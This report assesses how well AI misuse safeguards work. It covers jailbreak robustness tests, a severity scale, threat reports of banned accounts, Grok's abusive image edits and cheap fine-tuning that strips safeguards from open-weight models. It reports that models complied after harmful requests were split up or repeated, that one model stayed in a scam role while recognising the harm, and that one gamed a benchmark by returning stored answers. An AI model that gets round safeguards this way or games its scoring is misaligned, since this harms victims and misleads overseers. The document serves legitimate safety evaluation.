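Some of the parts that worked on the weaker models came from public forums, where FAR.AI says a person could find them in about fifteen minutes. xAI had aimed for its model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted requests in xAI's own tests, but a $58 search found a method that got the model to answer more than 15 in 20 of FAR.AI's restricted requests.

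GPT-5.6 Sol withstood FAR.AI's attacks, but the UK institute had broken its cyber safeguards in every round. OpenAI's fixes may explain some of the difference. The methods probably explain more, because FAR.AI recombined popular techniques while the institute's experts could use inside information to invent new ones. FAR.AI says that expertise multiplied the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold on some models, and that a good result does not certify a model as secure. The best attacker could also spend less than $14,000, since seven hours of an expert's time would cost $3,500 even at a hypothetical rate of $500 an hour.

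The ranking still helps distinguish developers who defend against known attacks from those who don't. FAR.AI says other developers already use defences against every weakness it found, which fits the UK institute's view that protection depends mostly on effort. The test didn't include models from Meta or any Chinese developer.

### How serious a jailbreak is

People also disagree about what counts as a jailbreak. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed to have found one soon after Fable 5's launch, and that Anthropic said it wasn't real. To settle such disputes, Anthropic has drafted a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. OpenAI says it is also working with industry partners on a common rating system.

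The draft scale runs from 0 (none) through low, medium and high to 4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times worse than the one below. The rating comes from four scores.

| What the reviewer scores | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | Gives expert-level results or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | Works on a single software flaw | Works on many targets or kinds of attack |
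| Ease of use | Needs skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Takes months of specialist work, or a trusted person keeps it secret | Already public |

The reviewer adds up the scores to get a provisional level. If the capability gain is zero, the rating is 0 regardless of the other scores. The reviewer may raise the level but not lower it. For example, the reviewer might raise it if a narrow, unreliable method had exposed an unknown critical flaw in widely used software, or if the developer had no quick way to fix the jailbreak.

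In Anthropic's Log4Shell example, a jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw in December 2021 would get the more serious rating. The same jailbreak would get 0 today, even though the model does the same thing both times.

This makes sense as a measure of added risk, but it means that a rating applies only to the day someone gives it. Once a competitor's poorly protected model can do the same work, a jailbreak of a well-protected one scores lower, even though nobody is any safer. A method's discoverability score is 0 while only the UK institute's testers know about it, and would rise to the maximum if the method leaked. The scale also covers only cybersecurity, so it can't be used to rate the biology jailbreaks that the institute timed in 2025.

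### From test hours to remaining risk

A severity rating helps a developer decide how urgently to respond, but deciding whether to release the model requires an estimate of how much harm would still get through. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* explains how the safety case by Clymer and colleagues, which the institute helped write, uses test results. The time testers took to get past the safeguards goes into a formula for expected harm, along with evidence about what the model can do and who might misuse it. The developer then compares the remaining risk with a limit it has set. After release, the developer keeps testing, for instance by paying people to report jailbreaks, and strengthens the safeguards or changes the release if the risk gets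 too high.

Testers often attack one component at a time, and adding up their times overstates the delay if a single trick beats several components.

An invented example shows how delay reduces harm and why testers care so much about universal jailbreaks. Suppose a harmful project needs 200 answers from a model, and 100 people would finish it if the model had no safeguards. Every 15 days of extra work makes half of the remaining people give up, and a working day is eight hours.

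| What each person has to do | Extra days | People who finish |
|---|---|---|
| Find a new 2-hour jailbreak for each answer | 50 | 10 |
| Find one universal jailbreak in 70 hours | about 9 | 67 |
| Find one universal jailbreak in 7 hours | about 1 | 96 |
| Copy a published universal jailbreak in 10 minutes | almost 0 | 100 |

An attacker using narrow jailbreaks has to do more work for every answer, while a universal jailbreak takes work only once. In the example, a 2-hour obstacle that people meet 200 times protects far better than a 70-hour obstacle that they meet once. OpenAI applies the same reasoning to cyberattacks, which it says take dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model. If each exchange needed its own jailbreak, the attack would become slow and expensive.

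The weak point is the rate at which people give up. Testers can measure the hours, but the developer has to estimate this rate from expert judgement. If it took 60 days of extra work instead of 15 to make half of the people quit, the number who finish in the first row would rise from 10 to 56, and the harm would be more than five times as great with the same safeguards and test results.

### Expert hours and criminal hours

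It is difficult to estimate how long a criminal would need from how long a tester took, because the estimate could be too high or too low. Most criminals are worse than professional testers at getting past safeguards, can't see the classifiers' decisions as testers sometimes can, and risk losing their accounts. OpenAI notes that its private testers build up knowledge from one launch to the next, so their times could fall even if the safeguards stayed the same.

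On the other hand, a testing contract ends and a criminal's interest may not. There are also far more potential attackers than testers. Suppose, for illustration, that testers spent 3,000 hours on Fable 5 without finding a universal jailbreak, and that every hour had the same chance of success. If a discovery took m hours on average, the chance of finding none would be

P(none) = e^(−3000/m)

This comes to about 5% when m is 1,000. The test would then be fairly good evidence that a discovery takes more than 1,000 hours on average, which is more than most individuals would spend. But Anthropic says it had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people. If 10,000 of them tried for an hour each, and the true average were 1,000 hours, they would make about ten discoveries. The real number would probably be lower, because amateurs make less progress per hour than experts. Even so, a result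 that is strong evidence about one attacker may not be strong evidence about a large public.

Automation may also reduce the human hours needed. Anthropic reports that US and UK government testers built a system that repeatedly improved a weak jailbreak until it became an effective universal one. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. An attacker with such tools would need money for computing more than time, which is one argument for measuring robustness in dollars, as FAR.AI does.

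Sharing matters more than how much effort one person needs to get past the restrictions. If an expert spends seven hours finding a method and 1,000 people use it, the effort averages about 25 seconds per person. A safety case that relies on individual effort can therefore fail very quickly once someone posts a working method.

Developers mainly respond to a jailbreak by trying to block it before many people have used it. There is evidence that these fixes last. When OpenAI tried earlier cyber jailbreaks on Astra, none produced a working exploit that met the criteria of OpenAI's test. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days, at some commercial cost, so that it can study attacks and block them. Developers of open-weight models can't study and block attacks this way.

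A developer also has to know about a jailbreak before it can fix it. Government testers and bug bounty hunters report what they find, but a criminal has good reason to keep a jailbreak secret, so the developer has to detect it in user traffic.

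## What recorded misuse shows

Developers publish threat reports on some of what they detect in user traffic, describing accounts they have banned and what those accounts' users were doing. Tests can measure how hard a restriction is to get past, but only records of real misuse can show whether restrictions reduce harm, and so far they have answered that question only in part.

### 832 banned accounts

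Anthropic has published the most detailed figures. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and Anthropic's investigators found the accounts. They were only some of those banned that year, because the analysis needed enough detail to classify their activity under MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques.

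Most of these 832 people used Claude to prepare attacks, with 560 (67.3%) using it to develop malware and 64.7% using it to disguise files or code. Only 54 (6.5%) used it for lateral movement, which means spreading between machines inside a network they had already entered.

Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. The score adds up how threatening the person seemed, how much the model contributed to the harm requested, and how much damage resulted or could have. The share of accounts with medium risk or higher rose from 33% to 56% between the first and second halves of the year.

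This does not show that damage rose. The score is a sum, so someone who builds working malware gets points for it even if there is no sign of a victim. Guru and colleagues say the scores measure how concerning a case is, not whether an attack will succeed.

They also say better detection may explain part of the rise. To explain all of it, Anthropic would have had to become about 2.5 times better at catching higher-risk accounts relative to lower-risk ones. That is possible, since Anthropic was expanding its investigations, but behaviour also seems to have changed. The median account used 16 techniques in both halves of the year, and that number might have risen if investigators had simply started to see more of what each person did. The mix of techniques also shifted from building tools towards work inside victims' networks, such as listing user accounts and automating data theft.

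The data provide little evidence about the strictest restrictions, because the period they cover ended before Anthropic launched Fable 5. Guru and colleagues describe real-time blocking of prohibited cyber requests as one way Anthropic has since used such findings. For much of that year, these people probably faced trained refusal and the risk of a ban more than strict classifiers.

### Blocked at once or found after the damage

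Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases and says they are not typical. They fall into seven areas of harm.

| Area | What Anthropic or Claude stopped | What happened anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber operations | A criminal's attempts to reach an unreleased Claude model all failed | Criminals stole over a terabyte of data from one technology provider |
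| Influence operations | Claude refused to name real people in the Central African Republic as militants | A radio station there broadcast the operation's pro-Russian content daily |
| Surveillance | Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from one Iranian actor | A consultant in Mali built a system to monitor about 25 million SIM cards |
| Scams and fraud | Almost nothing in the conversations Anthropic sampled | Over 4,700 invented dating profiles talked to at least 25,000 people in two weeks |
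| Biological misuse | A classifier blocked requests for help with a grant application to make a virus more harmful | Claude later helped edit the same project's research papers |
| Conventional weapons | Claude's safeguards blocked many requests from missile developers in Yemen | The developers test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success |
| Distillation (copying a model's abilities) | Most of one laboratory's 12,000 trial attempts to extract Claude's reasoning failed | Anthropic counted over 151 million exchanges from Alibaba's campaign |

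WDBO's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that the company blocked each malicious activity it identified. Anthropic usually says it "disrupted" the activity, which often means it banned the accounts after their users had already got much of what they wanted. For example, a Russian espionage group took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority, and a lone French-speaking activist got inside at least 14 of 42 political and media targets.

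Claude resisted misuse best when a request was openly harmful. The Iranian actor who was refused nine times in ten had more success after splitting the work into small, ordinary-looking programming tasks. In China, Claude first refused to write a police report on "stability maintenance", but when the user asked again, it produced guidance that named ten private citizens for "control". The dating scam met little resistance because its instructions looked like ordinary role-play and no single conversation revealed the fraud. In a few sampled conversations, Claude recognised the harm in its reasoning but stayed in character.

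Bans often came too late or didn't last. The Malian system runs on local models, so banning the consultant's account didn't stop it. For a month, the activist used API keys (credentials that let software use a model) stolen from other customers. Someone running a fake-news operation in Bangladesh rotated through 29 accounts.

Some of the disrupted operations were doing little harm. A French advertising agency published at least 8,913 articles on about 70 invented news sites, but few real people seem to have engaged with the articles. Anthropic says the same of most of the influence content it found. Banning such an operation counts as a success in a threat report even if it prevents almost no harm.

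The biology cases contain the best evidence that output restrictions changed what people got. In May 2026 a classifier blocked requests for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have made the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. The block prompted an investigation, which led Anthropic to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists in unsupported countries covert access to Claude. A classifier can therefore help a developer find misuse even if the user gets the answer elsewhere. The platform was back within days of the ban, and the platform's developer set it up to send sensitive biology requests to more permissive models, with Claude writing much of the code.

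In another case, a researcher planned experiments on adapting bird flu to mammals. Anthropic's classifiers blocked this kind of work on its stronger models, so the researcher spent weeks using Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which were among its weakest. Anthropic estimates that their help was mainly clerical. The restriction didn't stop the project, but it probably reduced Claude's contribution.

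The classifiers blocked little of the work in the other three biology cases because they were not designed to stop it. In one case, Claude Opus 5 took about an hour to draft a grant application on how the virus family that includes smallpox evades immunity. Anthropic concludes that classifiers can't reliably judge intent in such research and that developers should offer the most advanced biological help only through trusted access.

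None of these five cases is a confirmed attempt to cause harm. Anthropic calls the people involved working scientists and doesn't assert that they meant harm. Jacob Klein, who leads the company's threat intelligence, said Anthropic did not know whether anyone meant to turn the chikungunya research into a weapon, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026). A count of misuse cases can therefore include legitimate work as well as miss real misuse.

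### Why Fable and Mythos are almost absent

Apart from one case of distillation, none of the misuse in the September report involved Fable or Mythos models. People used the Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic says Fable's and Mythos's safeguards greatly reduce their ability to carry out harmful cyber tasks, which may be why it found no malicious cyber activity on them, but there are at least three other explanations.

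One is time. Because of its June launch and the suspension that followed, the public had Fable 5 for only about two of the nine months. Several operations ended before it existed. A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose there were 36 cases other than distillation, spread evenly over the period, and that a tenth of misusers would have chosen Fable whenever it was available. The expected number of Fable cases would be

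36 × 2/9 × 0.10 = 0.8

and the chance of seeing none would be e^(−0.8), or about 45%. Finding none would then be unremarkable even if Fable's safeguards deterred nobody. If 40% of misusers would have chosen Fable, the expected number would be 3.2 and the chance of seeing none about 4%. The absence would then be fairly strong evidence that something kept them away. Anthropic hasn't published the figures needed to choose between these assumptions.

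Another explanation is that fewer people used these models. This is very plausible for Mythos, which only a small, selected group could use. It is less obvious for Fable, which Anthropic had made available to hundreds of millions of people, although many of them may have stayed with an older model.

Anthropic may also have missed some misuse, since it learned of the Central African operation from outside investigators and of one in Kenya from OpenAI. The Next Web mentions White House claims that the Chinese company Moonshot distilled Fable, whereas Anthropic's account of Moonshot describes traffic that went mostly to Opus. But Anthropic keeps customer data for Fable for 30 days, which should make misuse harder to miss.

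The distillation case is better evidence than the absence of other cases because Anthropic saw someone try to copy Fable and give up. Zhipu, a Chinese developer, wanted the model's cybersecurity abilities, and Anthropic says its safeguards degraded the results until Zhipu stopped. Zhipu's staff then continued the project with Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model because they judged the safeguards on those models to be weaker.

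Fable was available only briefly, which could explain most of the lack of reported misuse. The Zhipu case shows that Fable's restrictions stopped at least one serious attempt, but the lack of other cases doesn't show how well the safeguards work.

### OpenAI's threat reports

OpenAI's reports describe similar activity. Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026) reports that in February OpenAI banned accounts linked to romance scammers, Chinese law enforcement and a smear campaign against Japan's prime minister. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a network in Cambodia that posed as a dating agency to target young men in Indonesia, using an automated chatbot and people who typed prompts into ChatGPT by hand. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) covers an operation that invented American and Chinese immigrant personas to encourage an influencer's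 criticism of the United States. Its operators also asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins and manage interactions on several social networks.

In OpenAI's reports, as in Anthropic's, people used AI to do familiar kinds of fraud and propaganda with less labour, which makes it less likely that the pattern is peculiar to Anthropic. But both companies publish only selected cases, so readers can't tell from their reports which company's restrictions prevent more misuse. A company that reports more cases may have more misuse, have better investigators or be more willing to publish.

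OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) points out that people who misuse AI typically combine it with ordinary websites and social media accounts, and sometimes use several AI models in one operation. Each company then sees only part of the operation. The Chinese dating-app studio in Anthropic's report used Claude for conversation, another developer's model to suggest replies for its human workers, and an image model for profile pictures. If one developer bans such an operation, it will record the case as closed, even if the operation replaces that developer's model and continues.

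### Grok's images before and after the restrictions

Image generation offers something closer to a before-and-after test. In late December 2025 xAI, which owns the social network X, let X users ask its Grok model to edit photographs, and Grok posted the results publicly. After Elon Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini on 31 December, users flooded it with requests to undress women and children in real photographs. xAI then added restrictions in two steps:

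- On 8 or 9 January (accounts differ), it limited image generation through Grok on X to paying subscribers. Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) notes that people could still use the separate Grok app without paying.
- On 14 January, X said Grok would no longer edit images of real people to put them in revealing clothing. According to DW, this applied to paying users too, and X also blocked the generation of such images in places where they are illegal.

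Several counts of the images used different methods or criteria. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, used AI models to sort 525,000 images for the New York Times and checked a selection by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, took a random sample of 20,000, and its count included images of anyone in underwear or swimwear. Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reported the researcher Genevieve Oh's count of sexualised images per hour.

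The best data from after the restrictions come from Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*. They collected two million public Grok conversations and examined about 50,000 in which Grok had made an image. An AI model flagged possible cases of sexualised images of real people made without their consent, and a person then reviewed every flagged conversation.

| Period | Restriction on X | What the researchers found |
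|---|---|---|
| 22–30 December | Neither | 311,762 images of all kinds |
| 31 December–8 January | Neither | Over 4.4 million images, at least 41% of them sexualised images of women (Conger and colleagues) |
| 29 December–8 January | Neither | About 65% sexualised images of women, men or children (Center for Countering Digital Hate) |
| 5–6 January | Neither | About 6,700 sexualised images an hour (Oh) |
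| After the first restriction | Paying users only | About 1,500 an hour (attributed to Oh) |
| 19 February–27 March | Both | Non-consensual sexualised images in about 3% of image conversations (Fontana and colleagues) |

Oh's figures suggest the number of sexualised images fell by 78% after the first restriction. The later figure is second-hand, from a news digest called The Gentle Light. The earlier one dates from the height of the craze, so some of the drop might have happened without the restriction. Conger and colleagues also found that the number of images fell significantly once users had to pay.

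The second restriction worked best against images of people in bikinis, which it specifically named. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. CP24's *Elon Musk’s Grok appears to modify image generation after outcry* (2026) reports that Grok sometimes described a scene or made a toned-down picture instead of complying. In a test reproduced by LexisNexis, a reporter told Grok that a colleague definitely did not consent, and Grok still produced two images of the colleague in a bikini. OECD's *Grok AI Continues to Generate Non-Consensual Sexualized Images Despite Restrictions* (2026) describes the wider Reuters investigation, which also found that Grok continued to produce such images.

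Some use also moved off X or had never been on it. Desmarais (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok still being used to generate explicit images*, reports that the non-profit AI Forensics examined 2,000 Grok conversations on 19 January, five days after the second restriction. The overwhelming majority depicted nudity or sexual activity, although not all such content involves a real person. People could avoid the limits on X by using Grok's website or its image and video tool. Those images were private, so nobody outside the company could count them properly.

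The fall from 41% or 65% to 3% may partly reflect different definitions. Fontana and colleagues counted a case only if the user explicitly asked for a sexualised image of a real person and Grok complied. They also couldn't retrieve the images for 1,436 conversations, some of which X may have removed for breaking its rules. Even if all of those had been abusive, the share would have been under 6%. If the rate of abuse had not fallen, the Times's definition would have to cover about 14 times as many images as Fontana and colleagues' definition. That seems unlikely, because so many of the January requests were to undress people in real photographs.

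So there was probably a large fall on X. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* adds some support, reporting that researchers interviewed by WIRED thought filters added since January had reduced "undress" images of real people, and that users were complaining about the tighter moderation. But the fall may also have had other causes. Several governments opened investigations in January, and a craze that began with one post might have faded by itself. The evidence suggests that the restrictions helped, but does not show how much of the fall they caused.

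Fontana and colleagues also found that the 1,526 confirmed cases that still got through came from 839 users. Of these, 170 repeat requesters accounted for 56% of the cases, and the nine most active users for 20%. If those nine had lost their accounts and not returned, a fifth of the recorded cases might have been prevented without any improvement in the filter. Most of the cases combined several kinds of edit, such as changing the clothing and then the pose. A filter that judges each request separately can miss the combined effect of the edits.

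Restricting new images also leaves existing ones in place. Holyrood's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month* reports that the Center for Countering Digital Hate found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample, 29 of which were still publicly accessible on 15 January.

Before Grok's new feature, people could make such images with other tools, but they had to find a tool, upload a photograph and post the result themselves. Grok let them do all of this with one public reply. The surge suggests that many users would not have bothered otherwise, so even a modest obstacle can prevent a lot of casual abuse. It may not deter a criminal group that expects to make money from an attack, or a state espionage agency.

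### Why the records give no prevention rate

A prevention rate compares the harm that happened under the restrictions with the harm that would have happened without them:

prevention rate = 1 − (harm with restrictions ÷ harm without restrictions)

Threat reports don't give either quantity. They leave out harm from cases the developer never found, and the number of cases it finds depends on how hard it looks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer catches and bans 20% of 500 misusers in one year and 50% of 300 the next. Bans rise from 100 to 150 even though the number of misusers has fallen by 40%.

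The developer also often can't see how people use an answer outside its service. Anthropic says it can watch people build an influence operation on Claude, but once the operation goes live, the company has to rely on public sources and other companies for information. It may never learn whether malware made with Claude reached a victim.

The harm that would have happened without restrictions is even harder to estimate, because deterred people leave little or no trace. Someone who hears that Fable blocks hacking requests and never tries to make one doesn't appear in Anthropic's data. Someone who asks once, gets a refusal and gives up may appear only as a blocked request, which looks much like a false positive. The number of blocked requests isn't a good measure of prevented harm either, since a persistent person can be blocked fifty times and still succeed on the next attempt.

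Threat reports tend to make restrictions look less effective than they are, because people who give up after one refusal rarely do enough to warrant a case study, while those who get through can generate months of evidence. But the reports also omit misusers who avoid detection altogether, who may be the most capable, and this can make restrictions look more effective than they are.

Finally, nobody can observe how much misuse would have occurred in the same months without the restrictions. Over the year that Guru and colleagues studied, models became more capable, more people used them, and attackers shared better tools for running them. Misuse might have risen even if the restrictions prevented a great deal of it, or fallen because users moved to another company's model.

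### Data that would help

Developers could estimate how much misuse they miss by having testers imitate real misusers on ordinary accounts, without telling the monitoring team, and recording how many the team catches. They could also compare two independent lists of misusers. Suppose a developer's own systems found 400 misusers, outside tips named 50, and 20 people were on both lists. The systems caught 40% of the people named in tips, which suggests that the 400 they found are about 40% of all misusers, or 1,000 in total. This estimate would be too low if both methods tended to find the same careless people, but it would still be more informative than a count of bans.

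To separate changes in behaviour from changes in detection, a developer could run the same version of its detection system on a random sample of traffic every few months and publish the rate of misuse per million requests. These figures would make the rise from 33% to 56% reported by Guru and colleagues much easier to interpret. The developer would have to define misuse in advance and state how much of its traffic it can't inspect. For example, Anthropic has agreed to keep no data for some business customers, and the covert biology platform used such a service to hide its content.

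It would also help to know what people do after a block. A developer can see whether an account rephrases the request, moves to a weaker model, or stops, but to learn whether the person goes to a competitor, companies would have to share information on banned users, as OpenAI did with Anthropic in the Kenyan case. If they published rates instead of selected stories, outsiders could see how often a block ends an attempt and how often the person just continues with another model or company.

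The most convincing evidence would come from introducing a new restriction for some users before others. Few people would accept such a delay for a restriction on help with biological weapons, but a developer could do it with a new spam or scam filter, choosing at random which accounts get it first and comparing victims' reports about the two groups. X may already have the data for a rougher version, since it blocked some images only in countries where they are illegal. Comparing those countries with others, before and after the change, could help separate the effect of the block from that of users losing interest in the craze.

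## Whether misusers can get the same help elsewhere

A restriction that stops nearly every misuser of one model prevents little harm if most of them then get equal help from another. Sceptics think this is the usual result. Their argument has four steps:

1. Other models give similar help. Some are open-weight, so nobody can enforce restrictions on them, and some closed ones have weak safeguards.
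2. Switching to one of them costs little money, time or skill.
3. Misusers who meet a restriction therefore switch, and get about as much done as before.
4. One developer's restrictions thus mostly move misuse to other models, while its legitimate users bear the cost.

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan come closest to holding this view in full. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues think it applies more to the future, when more developers will have capable models. Helen Toner accepts it for abilities that have had time to spread, but not for new ones.

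Other sceptics doubt that the help matters much, wherever it comes from. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) found that research on AI and biological risk was often speculative or weak in its methods, and that it suggested no immediate risk from the models of the time. If a model's help is useless to an attacker, it makes no difference who else offers it. This objection is therefore separate from the one about availability, where the help is valuable and one developer's restriction fails only because the others don't have one too.

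### How far open-weight models trail

The best recent figures are for cybersecurity. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that two open-weight models, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, performed about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. Also in July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 and found that it trailed the leading American closed models.

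Estimates for AI in general are older and vaguer. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites a 2024 estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the gap was 5 to 22 months, depending on the task.

There seems to be no comparable figure for biology. The closest evidence comes from *ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether AI agents could rebuild a protein-design tool from the paper describing it. Versions built by Kimi K3, an open-weight model, averaged 92% of the original's score. That was about level with one leading closed model, GPT-5.6 Sol (90.5%), and well behind another, Claude Opus 5 (109.5%). However, the task tests programming at least as much as biology.

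Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026. If the cyber gap of four to seven months also applied to it, an open-weight model would match its cyber abilities between October 2026 and January 2027. It could take longer, because Fable 5's underlying model was a large step up from Opus 4.8 on some cyber tests.

Many misusers can get help without waiting for an open-weight model. FAR.AI's automated search got past the restrictions on xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro for a few hundred dollars at most. Anyone who can run such a search already has an alternative to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, provided those two models are capable enough for their plans.

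### Taking the restrictions off an open-weight model

A developer can supply a safety classifier with an open-weight model, but anyone who downloads the model can leave the classifier out. Removing trained refusals takes a little more work, because it requires further training, known as fine-tuning. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier experiments in which brief fine-tuning undid such protections using very little computing power.

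Özcan and colleagues add that people can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards while adapting it for a harmless purpose. Licence terms offer little protection because developers can rarely enforce them. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that the institute considers open-weight models particularly hard to safeguard and believes progress on defending them has been more limited.

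A more durable method is to leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) tested this on language models in *Deep Ignorance* and found that undoing it took far more fine-tuning than undoing trained refusals. Even so, Maiwald and colleagues estimate that the computing needed to undo it would cost less than $100 for an attacker who already had suitable data and knew how to use it.

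Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom work at AISI, then tested the method on biology models. A protein language model learns from protein sequences much as a chatbot's model learns from text, and scientists use it for tasks such as predicting a mutation's effects. Developers usually release these models with open weights. The researchers trained versions of a popular one, ESM-2, in five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). They trained some versions on all the data and others on data without viral proteins.

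Removing the viral data reduced performance on viral proteins, especially in large models, and had little effect on other proteins. On a test of predicting the effects of mutations, the unfiltered models improved a great deal from the smallest size to the largest. The filtered models made 36% of that improvement on viral proteins and 99% of it on other proteins.

The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on the missing data. In the most expensive case, restoring the lost performance took 12 to 20 hours on a single H100, a chip widely used for AI, and cost $47 to $79. This excludes the cost of finding the data, but most of the data is public. According to AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), developers have sometimes cited filtering to justify releasing weights openly. Filtering is a poor justification for models of this size because it can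 be reversed for under $80.

It might be a better one for much larger models, because the cost of recovery rose with model size. The researchers also trained only one model for each combination of size and data. Their tests measure skill at predicting properties of viral proteins, which is not the same as the ability to cause an epidemic.

The models learned little about a family of viruses from data on other families, which is more encouraging for people who want to restrict access. If a developer or government could control who gets the data on the most dangerous viruses, people without that data would have trouble making up for it by training a model on other viruses.

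### Rebuilding a tool that its developer keeps closed

Some developers of biology tools publish a paper but keep the tool itself private, either to sell it or to prevent misuse. Muthupandiyan and colleagues, at AISI and the biosecurity group SecureBio, tested whether AI agents could rebuild such tools. They gave each agent the original training data, 12 hours on one modest graphics chip and no internet access. Some agents got the full paper and others only its abstract. The researchers scored one function of each rebuilt tool against the original.

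| Tool | Code public? | Average score of the rebuilt versions, as a share of the original's | Average cost of an attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unnamed tool for designing molecules | No | 99–102% | $12.73 |
| ProteinMPNN, which designs protein sequences | Yes | 68–110% | $19.22 |
| RFdiffusion3, which generates protein structures | Yes | No clear success | $31.24 |

The unnamed tool is the best test of restricted access because its code has never been public. All four agents, including the open-weight Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8, matched its score for about the price of a meal. But it was the simplest of the three tools, and the score counted only whether the molecules were chemically valid, not whether they would do anything useful or harmful.

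The agent did well on ProteinMPNN partly because it remembered details of the tool from training. The tool dates from 2022 and many people have copied it, and an AI judge found signs of this recall in 17 of 24 attempts.

The agents did much worse on RFdiffusion3. GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 100%, but it did so by returning known protein structures from a stored list instead of building the tool. Claude Opus 5 reached 60% in its best attempt, but nearly all its proteins lacked a common structural feature that 98 of the original tool's 100 proteins had. The time limit may partly explain the poor results, since the tool's own training code also failed when the researchers ran it for 12 hours.

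Publishing less would have protected these tools only slightly. Agents with the full ProteinMPNN paper averaged 92.2%, and agents with only the abstract averaged 84.5%. For the other two tools, the paper made no clear difference. But the researchers gave the agents the training data, which an outsider might not have. Developers who want to keep a tool restricted would probably gain more by guarding its training data than by leaving details out of the paper.

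GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* argues that developers of powerful dual-use biology models can't rely on data filtering, because coding agents can do the fine-tuning that reverses it. It recommends trusted access instead. The rebuilding results suggest that trusted access will stay effective longest for complex tools with private training data, and may already achieve very little for simple tools.

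### Copying a model by questioning it

Distillation can help open-weight developers catch up. Anthropic traced 151 million exchanges with Claude to Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models. That figure measures how much effort went into copying, but not how much ability the copying transferred.

Restrictions limit what a developer can copy by training on another model's answers, because a classifier that blocks an answer also keeps it out of the training data. When Zhipu tried to copy Fable's cyber abilities, the restrictions probably slowed the spread of the most advanced abilities, but weaker protection on other models let Zhipu keep copying less advanced ones.

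The size of the gap between open and closed models depends partly on the restrictions, which complicates the argument of sceptics who take the gap as given and conclude that restrictions are pointless. The gap has been shrinking so far, but it might grow if every leading developer resisted copying as well as Fable did in the Zhipu case.

### Whether AI helps novices in the laboratory

If AI gives misusers little help, it doesn't matter much whether they can get the same help elsewhere. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test in biology of how much AI helps, a randomised trial. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on tasks that model the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. They worked with a virus that doesn't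 cause disease. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. Nobody taught either group how to do the tasks.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant.

AI may still have made a difference, because so few people finished that the trial could easily have missed one. The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rate they saw, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised completion from 6.6% to about 12%, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling, which would have raised it to about 17%.

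Other results from the trial suggest a modest benefit. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without it, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. In an analysis they hadn't planned in advance, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. An enormous benefit from mid-2025 models is therefore unlikely, at least for novices.

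The trial compared AI with no AI, but a misuser blocked by one company can still use another company's model. If the trial had found a large benefit from AI, that result would therefore have overstated what a single developer could prevent by restricting its own model.

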